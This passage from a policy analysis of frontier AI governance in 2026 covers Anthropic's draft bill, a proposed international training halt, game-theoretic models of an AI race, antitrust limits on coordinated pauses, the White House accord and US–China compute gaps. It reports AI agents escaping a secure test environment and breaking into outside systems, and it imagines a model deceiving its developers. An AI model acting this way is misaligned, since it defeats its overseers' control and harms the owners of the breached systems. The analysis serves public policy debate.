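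The court would decide "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and it would have to consider how a suspension might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI, but Anthropic's would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. Calvin concluded that a dangerous model would probably be harder to block under the draft than under existing law.

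Hashim does think the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act, including in its rules on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. He also thinks it reflects how the government treated Anthropic in 2026. It was reasonable to want a judge involved after the June freeze, but a judge can protect a company from arbitrary orders without being required to ignore the agency's expertise and weigh only one side's losses.

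The draft, last edited on 29 September, is hard to reconcile with the blocking power that Anthropic endorsed in June and that Amodei wanted to widen in November. The Next Web reported the June endorsement in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Under the draft's terms, a model that deceived its developers while helping to build a successor might not count as an imminent risk of mass harm until it was too late to act.

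Amodei replied to this criticism in a post on 7 December. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports him as saying that some congressional offices had asked for the company's framework in legislative language, that his team had gone further than it should have, and that he had not read the result. *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), a report on the same post by the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, adds that he accepted responsibility and thought the clause overriding state laws was too broad. He said he would have read every word twice for a serious legislative effort.

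Parts of the text support him. Rijo found an empty section for findings, three alternative titles and blanks where the penalties should be. But the rules for the court are detailed and all favour developers, so unfinished drafting doesn't explain them.

The draft supports the charge of regulatory capture because it mainly protects every frontier developer from the government. Sacks and the Global Times expect a different form of capture, in which costly tests keep challengers out. But under the draft, tests would be cheap for everyone because self-certified evaluators would compete on price, and the compute threshold would have exempted some well-known open-weight models of 2025, including DeepSeek's R1.

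Amodei's lobbying record also complicates the charge. By his own account, he wrote alternative structures for SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and phoned the governor about it. In 2026, Anthropic pushed for laws stronger than SB 53 in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. People don't normally call it capture when a company seeks stricter laws. But the same few people are helping to write the rules in several states and in Washington, and the October draft shows how much can depend on what they put in.

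### The case for a halt

Other critics accept the companies' warnings but think their proposals are far too weak. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer the most detailed alternative in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable and that researchers do not know how to align such a system.

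The proposed agreement would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The limit is deliberately low. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so nobody could lawfully repeat either run. People could keep using existing models.

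To enforce the limit, member countries would find the world's AI chips and put them under supervision. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

They would also restrict research into better training methods. They admit that this is normally a bad idea, but argue that a cap on compute alone would become less effective each year as algorithms improve. The compute needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling about threefold a year. If that continued for a little over four years, a training run at the legal limit could match one that would have needed a hundred times as much compute when the agreement began. A single invention, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, can bring years' worth of ordinary progress at once.

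The United States and China would lead the agreement through a joint executive council. Export controls would remain, but mainly against countries that refused to join. This would remove much of the conflict between the companies' two aims, because China would help run the controls that now target it. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI will accept what the plan requires. Scher and colleagues say that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI" and that the halt might last decades.

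These critics would not wait for a longer lead or clearer signs of danger, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people run it as well as how companies train its successors. This applies especially to models that can automate AI research. OpenAI already sees early signs of such automation, so an agreement designed in 2025 to stop training before models became dangerous may now also need the more intrusive controls on how people run them.

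Amodei rejects a full pause. He used to object that models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but by his own account that is no longer true. Researchers could keep studying today's models during a pause. He still doubts that China would comply, and he objects that everyone would forgo medical and economic benefits in the meantime.

Another objection is that governments tracking chips and researchers could abuse their new powers. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but consider the alternative worse, because without a halt, between one and ten people could end up controlling superintelligence. Their proposal's weakest point is political, since they concede that neither government is worried enough to sign. They propose to begin with transparency and confidence-building measures, much as Amodei would begin with a ban on AI-made biological weapons. The two proposals differ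 on whether the United States should keep extending its lead while taking these first steps.

### Whether talk of a race helps to create one

*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, argues that the people who warn about an AI race are partly to blame for it. American officials and companies said that whoever built human-level AI first would gain a decisive advantage. The US government then cut China off from chips, and China put more effort into making its own, which seemed to confirm that there was a race. Political scientists would call this a security dilemma, in which each side's precautions look like threats to the other.

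The danger would grow as the technology improved. If either government believed the other was close to a decisive advantage, it might consider attacking data centres. Beijing might also move against Taiwan, which makes the most advanced American chips. The essay cites Amodei's own warning in 2017 that a race between the two countries could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

Some American companies stood to gain from the story of an AI race with China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Palantir and Scale AI cited China to argue for more military spending on AI, and both won large Pentagon contracts in the same period. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, observes that AI laboratories often cite China as the reason they can't stop, although the strongest pressure on them since ChatGPT's release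 has come from each other.

The companies can answer that they did not create the rivalry between the United States and China. In July 2017, five years before the first sweeping American chip controls, the Chinese government set a goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. President Trump also needs little persuading that AI is a race. The day after Amodei's essay was published, he played down calls to slow AI development and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Chinese developers would keep competing even if Anthropic changed its language.

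But the critics only have to show that the companies made a real rivalry worse, and the policy matters more to that case than the rhetoric. Export controls encourage China to make its own chips, and ChinAI argues that they may also lead it to rebuild its supply chains so that future controls can't reach them. Whether the controls are still worthwhile depends on how soon AI transforms the world. A temporary advantage in chips could be decisive if that happens within two or three years, as Amodei expects. If it takes a decade or more, the United States will have used up its best source of leverage before it was most needed.

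## Why companies do not slow down alone, and what rivals may lawfully agree

Frontier developers say they can't slow down alone, because their rivals would overtake them. If they followed Sacks's advice and agreed among themselves not to build superintelligence, they might break competition law.

Axios described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would be better off cooperating. That may be right. But companies that fear an accident enough would each slow down if they could trust the others to do the same, which players in a prisoner's dilemma would not. Such companies may need only trustworthy information about whether their rivals are slowing down, rather than the enforced rule that a prisoner's dilemma requires.

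### A game for two companies

Suppose two companies competing for a prize worth 10 must each decide whether to race or pace themselves. If they make the same choice, they split the prize equally. If only one races, it gets 9 and the other gets 1. The risk of an accident is 5% if both pace themselves, 20% if one races and 30% if both do. An accident destroys the prize, and each company loses a further 10, whoever caused it.

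A company's expected payoff is its share of the prize times the chance of avoiding an accident, minus the cost of an accident times its probability. If both companies pace, for example, each can expect 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 10 = 4.25. The numbers are only illustrative, but changing them slightly shows what the companies' choices depend on.

| | Risk of an accident | If an accident costs each company 10 | If an accident costs each company 20 |
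|---|---|---|---|
| **Both pace** | 5% | 4.25 each | 3.75 each |
| **Only one races** | 20% | 5.2 for the racer, −1.2 for the other | 3.2 for the racer, −3.2 for the other |
| **Both race** | 30% | 0.5 each | −2.5 each |

When the loss from an accident is 10, a company whose rival paces gets 5.2 by racing and 4.25 by pacing. If the rival races, the company gets 0.5 by racing and loses 1.2 by pacing. Racing is better in both cases, so both companies race and get 0.5 each, when they could have had 4.25 each by pacing. Promises to pace don't help, because each company would gain by breaking its promise even if it were certain the other would keep its own. A fine of 1 for racing is just enough to make pacing the better reply to a rival that paces, and a fine of 2 makes pacing better whatever the rival does.

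When an accident costs 20, a company whose rival paces gets 3.75 by pacing and 3.2 by racing, so neither wants to speed up first. But if the rival races, the company loses 3.2 by pacing and 2.5 by racing, so it does better to race too. The companies could therefore settle into pacing or racing, depending on what each expects of the other. Game theorists call this an assurance game. With these numbers, a company should pace if it thinks its rival is more than 56% likely to do so.

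The more costly an accident would be, the less sure a company needs to be that its rival will slow down too, and the required confidence falls quickly. Below a cost of about 16, even certainty is not enough to justify slowing down. At 17 the company must be at least 91% sure, but at 25 it need be only about 13% sure. Above 27, it should slow down even if it knows that the rival will race.

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply similar reasoning to the United States and China. They argue that a race to superintelligence would be so dangerous for both countries that the two face a problem of trust, not a prisoner's dilemma.

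### Why companies might still race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, who studied long-term risks from AI, contains the best-known model of this kind. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The fastest team wins, and the chance of a disaster depends on how careful that team was. The risk can rise when more teams take part and when each team is more hostile to a rival winning. It also rises when teams know more about their own and one another's capabilities.

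Hostility has a similar effect in the two-company game. Suppose an accident is a harm of 20, and a company counts losing to its rival as a harm of 4 instead of a gain of 1. It will then pace only if it is about 90% sure that the rival will too, up from 56%. American companies that think a Chinese victory would be a catastrophe are in roughly this position. They may fear accidents as much as anyone and still slow down only if they are almost certain that their rivals will too.

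The more rivals a company has, the harder it is to be sure that all of them will keep an agreement, and one defector is enough to spoil it. If a company has six rivals, each 90% likely to keep its word, and they decide independently, the chance that all six do so is only 53%. An agreement among a few American developers is therefore more plausible than one that also includes Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies, but it leaves more competitors free to race.

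The finding about information supports the worry that OpenAI's shared measurements of self-improvement could make a race worse. But Armstrong and his colleagues modelled what teams know about each other's capabilities, whereas a company in an assurance game needs to know whether the others are keeping a promise. Evaluators could in principle confirm that a developer had observed a waiting period without revealing how capable its model was.

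Companies may also race because they trust themselves too much. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, observes that each laboratory may believe it is more careful than its competitors and so decide to keep going. If an accident would mean a loss of 20, but a company thinks its own racing would raise the risk to only 10% rather than 20%, it expects 6.1 from racing against a rival that paces, far more than the 3.75 it would get by pacing. If both companies underestimate the danger in this way, both will race.

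Finally, a company counts mainly its own losses. Its shareholders can't lose more than they invested, but an accident with a powerful model could do far more harm to everyone else. A company may therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma even when society would much prefer that it slow down. This could also explain why so many employees signed the July letter while their companies kept racing, since an employee who fears for their family considers more harm than appears in the company's accounts.

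### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies have attached two opposite kinds of condition to their safety promises. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In the game, this amounts to racing if the rival races. Such a clause is understandable for one company, but if every developer had one, a single careless release could weaken safeguards across the industry.

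Anthropic attached the other condition in a June 2026 essay on recursive self-improvement. Felstead reports that Anthropic expected to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It thought slowing down alone would only change which company was in front. A meaningful pause would need several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

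This is how a company would behave in an assurance game, and it is a better kind of promise because it gives rivals a reason to slow down. But Anthropic stated only what it expected to do, and it set conditions that no group of companies is close to meeting. It has not yet had to give anything up to keep the promise.

In an older promise, OpenAI's charter says that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI (AI that can do most work at least as well as people) before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. Such a promise would make racing less attractive near the end, because the loser would share in the winner's project. But *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) points out that OpenAI never defines which projects would qualify. The charter's only example of a trigger is a better-than-even chance of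 success within two years, which someone would have to estimate, so OpenAI can always decide that no rival has met the conditions.

### What companies gave up in 2026

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking every AI lab to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. In 2026 some companies slowed down on their own, but only briefly.

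OpenAI paused model training after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. On 26 September, Fortune reported that the agents had again escaped a secure test environment and that OpenAI was pausing training a second time. Two days later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

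OpenAI would have carried on in a strict prisoner's dilemma, where companies can only choose between racing and pacing, but a real company can slow down a little. It loses much less by pausing for a few weeks than by falling from half the prize to a tenth of it. OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. A model that breaks into other companies' computers can bring lawsuits and government intervention, and customers don't want an assistant that ignores its instructions. Shelving a release is also limited restraint, because it doesn't by itself stop a company from using the model in its own research.

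Anthropic's restraint is easier to measure. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that the company delayed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lifland calculates that this will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, although he thinks the model his group used slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. The six weeks could still be worthwhile if the company uses them to improve its security or alignment methods, benefits that Lifland's calculation does not measure.

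Anthropic's 14-day wait should have a larger effect, because the company would repeat it with each model that advances the frontier. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's takeoff model and found that the 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by about four months.

Investors did not seem to mind the sacrifice. According to Parekh, Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, having dipped below their initial price of $83 the week before. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have liked the prospect of regulation or noticed how small the delay was. Still, it suggests that a company can show at least this much restraint without losing investors' support. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development*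 (2026), Altman says the shift towards safety will have a cost but will be worth it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) says OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, so postponing its stock-market listing need not leave it short of money.

Companies have quickly copied each other's less demanding steps. Within hours of Amodei's September essay, Altman said that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. No company has yet slowed down in a way that would hurt its business, or offered to match a rival that did.

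Amodei maintains that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead to act on its principles. He admits that although leading gives a company more influence over its rivals, staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic encourages others both to copy its safety practices and to race towards superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad trade-off if the practices are inadequate, especially since Amodei concedes that a company can also set an example from second place. In terms of the game, Anthropic's influence is useful only if it encourages rivals to pace themselves more than its progress pushes them to race.

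### Which agreements are risky

To get beyond these small steps, companies would have to make commitments to one another. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", which means a company can't defend them by showing it had a good reason. These include agreements to fix prices or limit output. A coordinated pause looks very much like an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or sell products.

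The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. A company that slows down by itself is fairly safe, because there is no agreement. Courts usually judge joint testing, research exchanges and common technical standards under the rule of reason. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025 without waiting for special permission. They used models that were already public, and Felstead suggests they may have done so because they feared that sharing unreleased ones would attract regulators.

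A pause is more difficult, and its design matters. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and tells the others, who stop work on similar models. The companies investigate the danger and resume work once they have met agreed safety thresholds.

The scheme would raise little legal concern if each company decided for itself whether to pause. If they signed a formal agreement to pause, a court might well find it illegal per se. They could instead each hire the same auditor to run the tests and tell them when to stop. Felstead thinks that would be easier to defend, because the companies would contract with the auditor and not with each other. But one company's failed test would still keep another company's product off the market.

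The legal problem is worst for the agreements most likely to work. In an assurance game, each company needs to know that the others have made a commitment, that someone will check it and that cheating has consequences. Felstead notes that a plaintiff would use these same features to prove an illegal agreement. The agreement Sacks recommended would be among the legally riskiest to sign, because it would directly commit competitors not to build a product.

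A safety motive might not make an agreement between rivals to slow down lawful, even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a rule that stopped engineers from bidding against one another on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. The Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public. An AI company defending a slowdown agreement would have to argue similarly that competition endangers the public.

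The engineers banned competitive bidding in general, while an AI agreement could apply only to models that failed a test, and only until they were fixed. Most of the people at risk from a dangerous model are also not its customers, so they can't protect themselves by buying a safer one. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient for such reasons. But a company's lawyers would have to warn it of years of litigation, with damages of up to three times the plaintiffs' losses.

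### The waiver Amodei wants

Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies six days after Amodei published his September essay. They accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow down, which would make their subscriptions less valuable, and want to represent other paying users across the country. Their main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals on the day he made them. They also argue that coordination began to take shape with the July letter.

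According to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation. Their case looks weak on the facts so far, because the executives did not endorse any particular limit. It would be much stronger if the same companies later announced a common limit on the rate of progress. The suit also shows that a company can be sued without having signed anything.

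Amodei had foreseen this problem in his September essay, where he suggested that the US government could mediate talks between the laboratories "or at least enable" them. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) describes Amodei's request as a narrow waiver that would let competitors discuss safety without the discussions themselves creating a legal problem. Governments would not have to take part in the discussions.

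A waiver that covered only discussions might help companies write common tests, but to set a binding limit on training they would need a broader waiver that also let them carry out what they agreed. This may be why people describe the companies' request so differently. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a "broad exemption" that would let them slow down together.

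How much a waiver protects companies also depends on who grants it. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce federal competition law, could promise not to sue. Companies can already ask the Justice Department for a "business review", which gives guidance on how the law applies to a specific plan. But federal enforcement decisions do not bind state attorneys general, and private plaintiffs like the four subscribers can also sue. Only Congress could remove most of the risk. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators had tried to do this through annual defence legislation.

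Congress could base an antitrust exemption on existing law. In his March 2026 article, Felstead suggests extending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which protects joint research. The act guarantees that courts will judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the plaintiffs' actual losses. But it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead would allow such restrictions if they were clearly linked to reducing a risk, lasted for a limited time and were open to review. Another law, from 2015, exempts companies that share information about cyber threats, and Congress could write a similar exemption for sharing information about dangerous AI capabilities. This exemption would protect companies that warn one another about a danger, but not companies that agree to stop work because of it.

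The Trump administration has shown little enthusiasm for the companies' request for permission to limit development together. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that seek this permission while asking for more safety rules, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Outside government, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the idea "a ruse", a version of the regulatory-capture charge.

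### Guidance instead of an exemption

Competition specialists are less hostile to cooperation than this suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected the views of antitrust experts from across the political spectrum in November. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted the agencies to issue guidance on what companies may do. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety as an excuse for standards that limit competition. Another thought Congress would write a rigid exemption that technology would soon make obsolete, whereas agencies could amend or withdraw guidance more easily.

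The experts disagreed about whether safety should count at all. One thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation. Another objected that weighing safety against lost competition would take regulators outside their expertise, and that companies in other industries would soon ask them to weigh other social goals too. That expert cited the engineers' case but still favoured guidance. In it, regulators would probably have to state which safety agreements do not suppress competition, because they could not promise that a good cause excuses those that do.

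American companies had general guidance of this kind from 2000 until December 2024, when the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, objected to the withdrawal. In February 2026 the agencies opened an inquiry into replacing the guidelines, and the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026) set 21 May as the new deadline for responses. Felstead reports that several responses asked the agencies to protect safety work by AI laboratories. He wants new guidelines to explain when a court should judge a pause under the rule of reason. Such guidelines would not bind courts, but companies and judges could start from the reasoning in them.

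Companies can do a good deal about safety without waiting for new laws. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Altman welcomed a federal framework but said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the competition lawyer Evan Miller also thinks companies have more room to work together on safety than the argument over a waiver implies.

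Altman is right about most of what companies have promised so far. No law prevents one company from letting in evaluators, reporting its accidents, shelving a bad model or waiting before it uses a new one for research, so a company that cites competition law as a reason not to is making an excuse. But if a long slowdown makes sense only when rivals join it, as in the game, companies need an agreement or a law.

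A law would be simpler than a waiver. Felstead points out that if Congress required developers to stop at certain thresholds, the developers would be obeying the government and not conspiring with one another. Amodei's November proposals would therefore avoid much of the problem that his September waiver was meant to solve. A law would also penalize companies that did not slow down, which a waiver could not do. Without a penalty, companies in a prisoner's dilemma would be tempted to cheat even if they had permission to agree on a slowdown.

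### The position in Europe

A waiver from the US government would not protect companies in the European Union, where American developers also sell their models, because EU law has its own ban on agreements that restrict competition. Until 2004, companies could ask the European Commission to exempt a particular agreement in advance. Constantin notes that the EU then abolished these individual exemptions, so the Commission has no equivalent of Amodei's waiver to grant.

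Companies now have to judge for themselves whether an agreement qualifies for an exception. To qualify, the agreement must improve production or promote technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary and leave substantial competition in place. If the Commission later decides that the companies judged wrongly, it can fine them up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

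Common tests could probably meet these conditions. A shared limit on development would meet them less easily, because companies would have to argue that slower progress gives consumers better technology in the long run. If every leading developer joined, they would also have to show what competition remained. The Commission has created a limited safe harbour for standards that competitors write together, but only for sustainability. It could perhaps create a similar one for AI safety, although Constantin found in September that nobody had asked it to.

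### The White House accord

President Trump chose voluntary standards over a waiver or a law. On 29 September 2026 he and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. No Chinese company signed. Zuckerberg and Huang signed even though they had publicly opposed the federal standards body that the other companies wanted.

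The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control. First, the company monitors what its models can do and whether the models behave as intended, during training and deployment. This monitoring includes biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks, and companies should ensure that their models don't break into other systems. Second, an internal team checks whether the controls work and whether the company has fixed the problems it found. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives reports from all three and makes sure that the company acts on them.

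The layers address a real weakness in how companies handle warnings. On the day of the signing, Basu writes, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that heard directly from safety staff and outside auditors would make such warnings harder to dismiss, though it would still depend on directors willing to overrule the chief executive.

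The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The text says it may eventually make sense to write the measures into law or regulation, but the signatories committed to them without waiting for that. Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

The accord sets a safety standard, but none of its four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. It also does little to reassure rivals, because auditors report to the board of the company they audit. Anthropic's embedded evaluators can publish their findings without the company's approval, which gives other companies much better evidence of what it is doing. If all six companies adopted that practice, the accord could help them move towards pacing, provided each would rather slow down when the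 others do (an assurance game). If each would still gain by racing ahead while the others slowed (a prisoner's dilemma), they would also need penalties.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. Trump's support for these meetings doesn't exempt the companies from competition law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies would have gained no immunity even if officials had known about and tacitly approved their price-fixing scheme. Discussions about how to test models should carry little legal risk. To discuss when to release models, or how long to wait before training the next ones, the companies would need much stronger legal protection than a president's signature.

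## Whether a lead makes agreement with China easier or harder

The White House accord doesn't bind Chinese developers, and neither would any law from Congress. A slowdown of more than a few months therefore needs a longer American lead, China's agreement, or some of each. The companies expect the lead to help secure that agreement. A country well ahead can slow down first, withstand cheating by the other side, and offer concessions. But if equal limits would keep a country well behind, it has little reason to sign.

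Both arguments can be right, so a longer lead could make the United States more willing to negotiate and China less willing. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. If so, the lead matters mainly as insurance against cheating. But if each country would rather win, the United States has to offer China something in return for its consent, and the lead is the most valuable thing it can offer.

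### The size of the gap

The gap in capability is small. CAISI's comparison put China's best model of June 2026 about six months behind the American frontier. The essay *America First* also describes Chinese developers as trailing by "only months", although they have fewer resources.

The gap in compute is much larger. The research firm Rhodium Group published the newest estimate in *Recursive Self-Denial* on 2 December 2026. It compares the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese firms. Rhodium expects an American advantage of six or seven to one in 2027 unless Washington enforces tighter controls. AI Frontiers gave a higher estimate in April, between nine and twelve to one, but the two estimates may not measure the same things, so the difference doesn't show that China is catching up.

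Rhodium then works out what would happen under two American policies. In the first, the United States makes deals with China and lets Chinese firms rent American chips through large American cloud companies. In the second, it stops chip smuggling, restricts chip rentals and withdraws the licences for H200 sales.

| American advantage in compute | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
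|---|---|---|---|
| **Washington makes deals** | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| **Washington tightens controls** | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Tighter controls help the United States in every column. But opponents say the controls push China to build its own chip industry. If that effect were strong enough to determine how fast Chinese production grows, the choice for 2030 would be between tight controls with fast growth and loose controls with slow growth, both of which give a ratio of 5 to 1. Even then, tight controls would have produced a wider gap in 2027, which could matter more if AI is about to transform the world. Rhodium thinks the most likely policy is an inconsistent mix of tight and loose controls.

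Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, thinks people who say that pacing would let China win have misread China's capabilities. The title refers to the late 1950s, when many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, although it was behind. The comparison fits compute better than it fits models, because China has far fewer chips than the United States, but its models have stayed only about six months behind.

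### Compute or algorithms

In its May paper, Anthropic wrote that chips matter because most gains in AI capability "have historically come from simply using more" compute. Seven months later, however, its chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years (Kaplan, 2026). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Public estimates of the number of operations had usually been too high.

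The statements cover different periods, so both could be true. By the figures given earlier, the compute used in frontier training runs has grown about 4.2-fold a year, while the compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen about threefold a year. At those rates, bigger training runs account for about 57% of the combined growth, measured on a logarithmic scale. Algorithms would contribute more than bigger training runs if they improved more than 4.2-fold a year, or if growth in training runs slowed enough.

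However, Anthropic used the historical claim to argue for a policy in 2026, and Kaplan's statement is the better guide for that purpose. His statement weakens part of the case for export controls. An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, about 32,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in three months. Epoch AI expects Huawei alone to make the equivalent of 880,000 H100s this year. Huawei's chips are harder to train on, but a shortage of chips can't by itself keep a large Chinese company from attempting a run of that size.

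Anthropic's other argument, that searching for better algorithms also takes chips, is much stronger. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli 2026) uses a simple model in which software progress is proportional to research labour raised to the power 0.55, multiplied by research compute raised to the power 0.45. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so neither input is much use without the other.

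If two countries had equally good researchers but one had ten times the research compute, the model implies that country would progress about 2.8 times as fast. At Rhodium's ratio of 12 to 1, it would progress about 3.1 times as fast, and at 3 to 1, about 1.6 times. Automation would widen the difference, because AI researchers run on chips too. If they replaced human researchers entirely, and their number depended on the chip supply, a country with ten times the compute would progress ten times as fast.

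These figures are rough, because companies also use much of their compute to serve customers. They are still hard to reconcile with a Chinese lag of only six months, unless Chinese developers get a good part of their progress from abroad. These developers can read published research and distil American models. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, reports that American firms also build training data and sell it to Chinese laboratories. The controls don't restrict any of these sources the way they restrict chips, although Dagher thinks existing law could stop the data sales.

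### How long a lead lasts

Suppose the United States is six months ahead and both countries have been advancing at the same speed. American companies then slow to half speed while China continues at the same speed. They lose half a month of their lead each month, so the lead lasts 12 months. A 24-month lead, the most that Anthropic hopes for, would last 48 months. In general, a lead of L months lasts L / (1 − s) months if the leader moves at a fraction s of the rival's speed.

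How much the leader slows down makes no difference to how much extra time it gets. With a six-month lead, American companies could work at half speed for 12 months before their rival caught up. They would do six months' worth of work in that time, so they would gain six months for safety research. If they stopped completely, the rival would catch up in six months, and they would again gain six months. If the rival doesn't slow down, the leader can gain only as much time as the length of its lead, a limit that Amodei accepted in September.

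Distillation changes the result, because a follower that copies the leader slows down when the leader does. Suppose half of China's progress depends on American models. If the United States halves its speed, China slows to three quarters of its previous speed, and the lead shrinks by only a quarter of a month each month.

| American lead | Duration at half speed if China's progress is independent | Duration at half speed if half of it depends on American models |
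|---|---|---|
| **6 months** | 12 months | 24 months |
| **12 months** | 24 months | 48 months |
| **24 months** | 48 months | 96 months |

Distillation makes it harder to build a lead but easier to slow down once there is one. If half of China's progress comes from copying American models, a six-month lead gives American companies 12 extra months to slow down. If Washington stopped all distillation and the lead grew to ten months, they would have only ten. On these assumptions, a crackdown gives them more time only if it more than doubles the lead. Anthropic asks for both a crackdown and a slowdown without discussing this tradeoff.

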